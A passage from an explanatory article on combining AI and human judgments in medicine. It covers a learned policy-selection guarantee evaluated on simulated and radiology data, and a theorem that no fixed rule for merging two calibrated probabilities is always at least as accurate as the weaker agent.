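The predictions don't have to be right for every case. The designer names a class of policies to compete with, each of which is a complete plan for what to do in every case. The predicted average loss only has to be within *ε* of the true one for each policy in that class, and for the policy that the system itself selects. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

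1. The true loss of the selected policy is at most its predicted loss plus *ε*.
2. Its predicted loss is at most that of any competitor plus log|*A*|/*τ*. This small allowance exists because the system picks actions with some randomness, as a Boltzmann-rational person does. |*A*| is the number of actions, and a larger *τ* means less randomness.
3. The competitor's predicted loss is at most its true loss plus *ε*.

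The selected policy is therefore worse than the best policy in the class by at most 2*ε* + log|*A*|/*τ*. With 20 actions, *τ* = 100 and *ε* = 0.02, this bound is 0.07. If the loss is the error rate, the system could be up to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best policy. The bound only compares the selected policy with others in the class, so it is of little use if all of them are poor.

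To get predictions this good, the system starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. It then runs an automatic check on fresh data to find a policy whose predicted loss is clearly wrong, and corrects its predictions for that policy. It repeats these two steps until the check finds no such policy.

This requires the clinic to have already used each way of presenting advice, for each kind of case, at least some share *γ* of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to 1/(*γ*²*ε*²) is enough for each check, and that every method needs at least some multiple of 1/(*γε*²). If a clinic has shown a cautionary message in 1% of cases instead of 10%, it needs 10 times as much data by the second formula and 100 times as much by the first. It can't learn anything from the data about a display that nobody has tried. The guarantee also assumes that people will respond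 to each display as they did in the past, so it doesn't cover a radiologist who has become tired or learned to distrust the AI.

Gao and colleagues evaluated the method in three settings: a simulation of people who respond to displayed confidence, records of radiologists working with an AI, and house-price prediction. For the simulation, they fitted an existing model of behaviour to data from more than 30,000 real interactions. The system knew each simulated person's first answer and confidence, and could then accept the AI's answer or consult the person again with the AI's confidence displayed in one of several ways. It never saw the formula behind the simulation. These are the results for detecting sarcasm, where the score is accuracy minus the cost of consultations:

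| Cost of one consultation | Best baseline | Omnimechanism, boosting version | Omnimechanism, neural network | People consulted by the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.806 | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.792 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 1.6% |

The neural network consulted fewer people as the cost rose, as it should. It beat the best baseline by at most 1.6 points, and by almost nothing in a second task, on art. In the top row, the boosting version did slightly worse than the baseline, which the guarantee allows. Because the people were simulated, the results show only that the system can learn one plausible pattern of responses from data alone, not how well it would work with real people whose responses shift once the new displays are in use.

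### No free lunch

All of these methods need some evidence of how people's answers relate to the AI's answers and to the truth. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that there is no safe formula for the much easier method, in which a clinic just asks the AI and the radiologist how sure they are and combines the two numbers.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Two or more agents, who can be people or AIs, each give a calibrated probability. A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that turns these probabilities into one answer. It could round their average, take a majority vote or follow whoever is most confident. Peng and colleagues call a strategy:

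- reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent in every possible setting with calibrated agents;
- non-collaborative if it always gives the same agent's answer, as long as every agent's probability is strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent says exactly 50%, the strategy can give either answer but must always give the same one.)

The theorem states that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Unless a strategy nearly always defers to the same agent, it does worse than the weakest member of the team in at least one setting.

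A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinic follows whoever is more confident, and has these 41 films:

| Films | Truth | AI's probability of disease | Radiologist's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | healthy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 36 | disease | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | disease | 1 | 0.2 |

The AI and the radiologist are both calibrated. The AI assigns a 0.9 probability of disease to 40 films, of which 36 show disease, and the radiologist assigns 0.2 to 5 films, of which 1 does. Working alone, the radiologist gets 40 films right and the AI gets 37. The clinic follows whichever of them is more confident. On the first 4 films that is the AI, which is wrong, so the clinic also gets 37.

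If we add another 41 films on which the AI and the radiologist swap roles, each of them alone gets 77 of the 82 right, but following the more confident one gets only 74. Averaging their probabilities also gets 74, because the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55.

The general proof builds such a trap for any strategy that, for each agent *k*, gives the opposite of *k*'s answer at some set of reported probabilities. For each *k*, the proof constructs a group of cases in which the agents report these probabilities and the strategy's answer is wrong. It then adds one more group per agent, in which the correct answer is the opposite and which that agent can't tell apart from the first group. The size of this added group makes the agent's probability calibrated, and every other agent knows the correct answer in it for certain.

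An agent who agrees with the strategy in the trap makes the same mistake there but no others. An agent who disagrees is right in the trap and wrong only on their own extra group. That group is smaller than the trap, or equal to it at exactly 50%, because a calibrated agent sides with the majority of the cases they can't tell apart. So the strategy does no better than any agent and strictly worse than *k*. Mixing one such setting for each agent makes the strategy worse than all of them. The case where the favoured agent says exactly 50% needs a separate argument.

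The theorem has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated agent assigns a probability of 0 or 1, that answer is right whatever anyone else knows. One party could therefore make all the decisions, with the other overriding only those it is certain are wrong. Being 90% sure isn't enough. In the example, the AI's prediction of 0.9 is right for 36 of 40 films, but wrong for all 4 of those to which the radiologist assigns 0.2.

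A formula that uses only the two probabilities can't capture this, but a clinic's records could. They would show that the film is always healthy when one predicts 0.9 and the other predicts 0.2, and a rule based on them would get all 82 films right. In another clinic, the same pair of numbers might always mean disease, so that clinic would have to learn its own rule. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that let other methods succeed: independent predictions, and data on how the agents' predictions relate to the truth. They recommend data because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI looking at the same film will make independent predictions.

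The hiring method, the omnimechanism and a measured *V*(*x*) all escape the theorem in this way. Confounding-robust deferral also learns from joint records, and where these are too ambiguous it can leave the case with the doctor, in line with the theorem's one safe policy of always trusting the same agent. The theorem doesn't apply to Noorani and colleagues' system, because that system learns the correct answer after every problem and its guarantee covers lists, not the accuracy of a single yes-or-no answer.

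The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. It guarantees that each formula has a bad setting, but such settings may be rare. It also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If the clinic instead scores probabilities by their squared error, the average of the two agents' probabilities can never do worse than the less accurate agent, because the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors.

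Even good records are of limited use when the person knows things the system can't see. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a system that assigns cases must be able to identify which ones the person handles better and which the AI does. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information that never reaches the system. A clinic could learn that its radiologist outperforms the AI on a certain kind of film, but not which of those films she will interpret better because of a conversation with the patient that morning.
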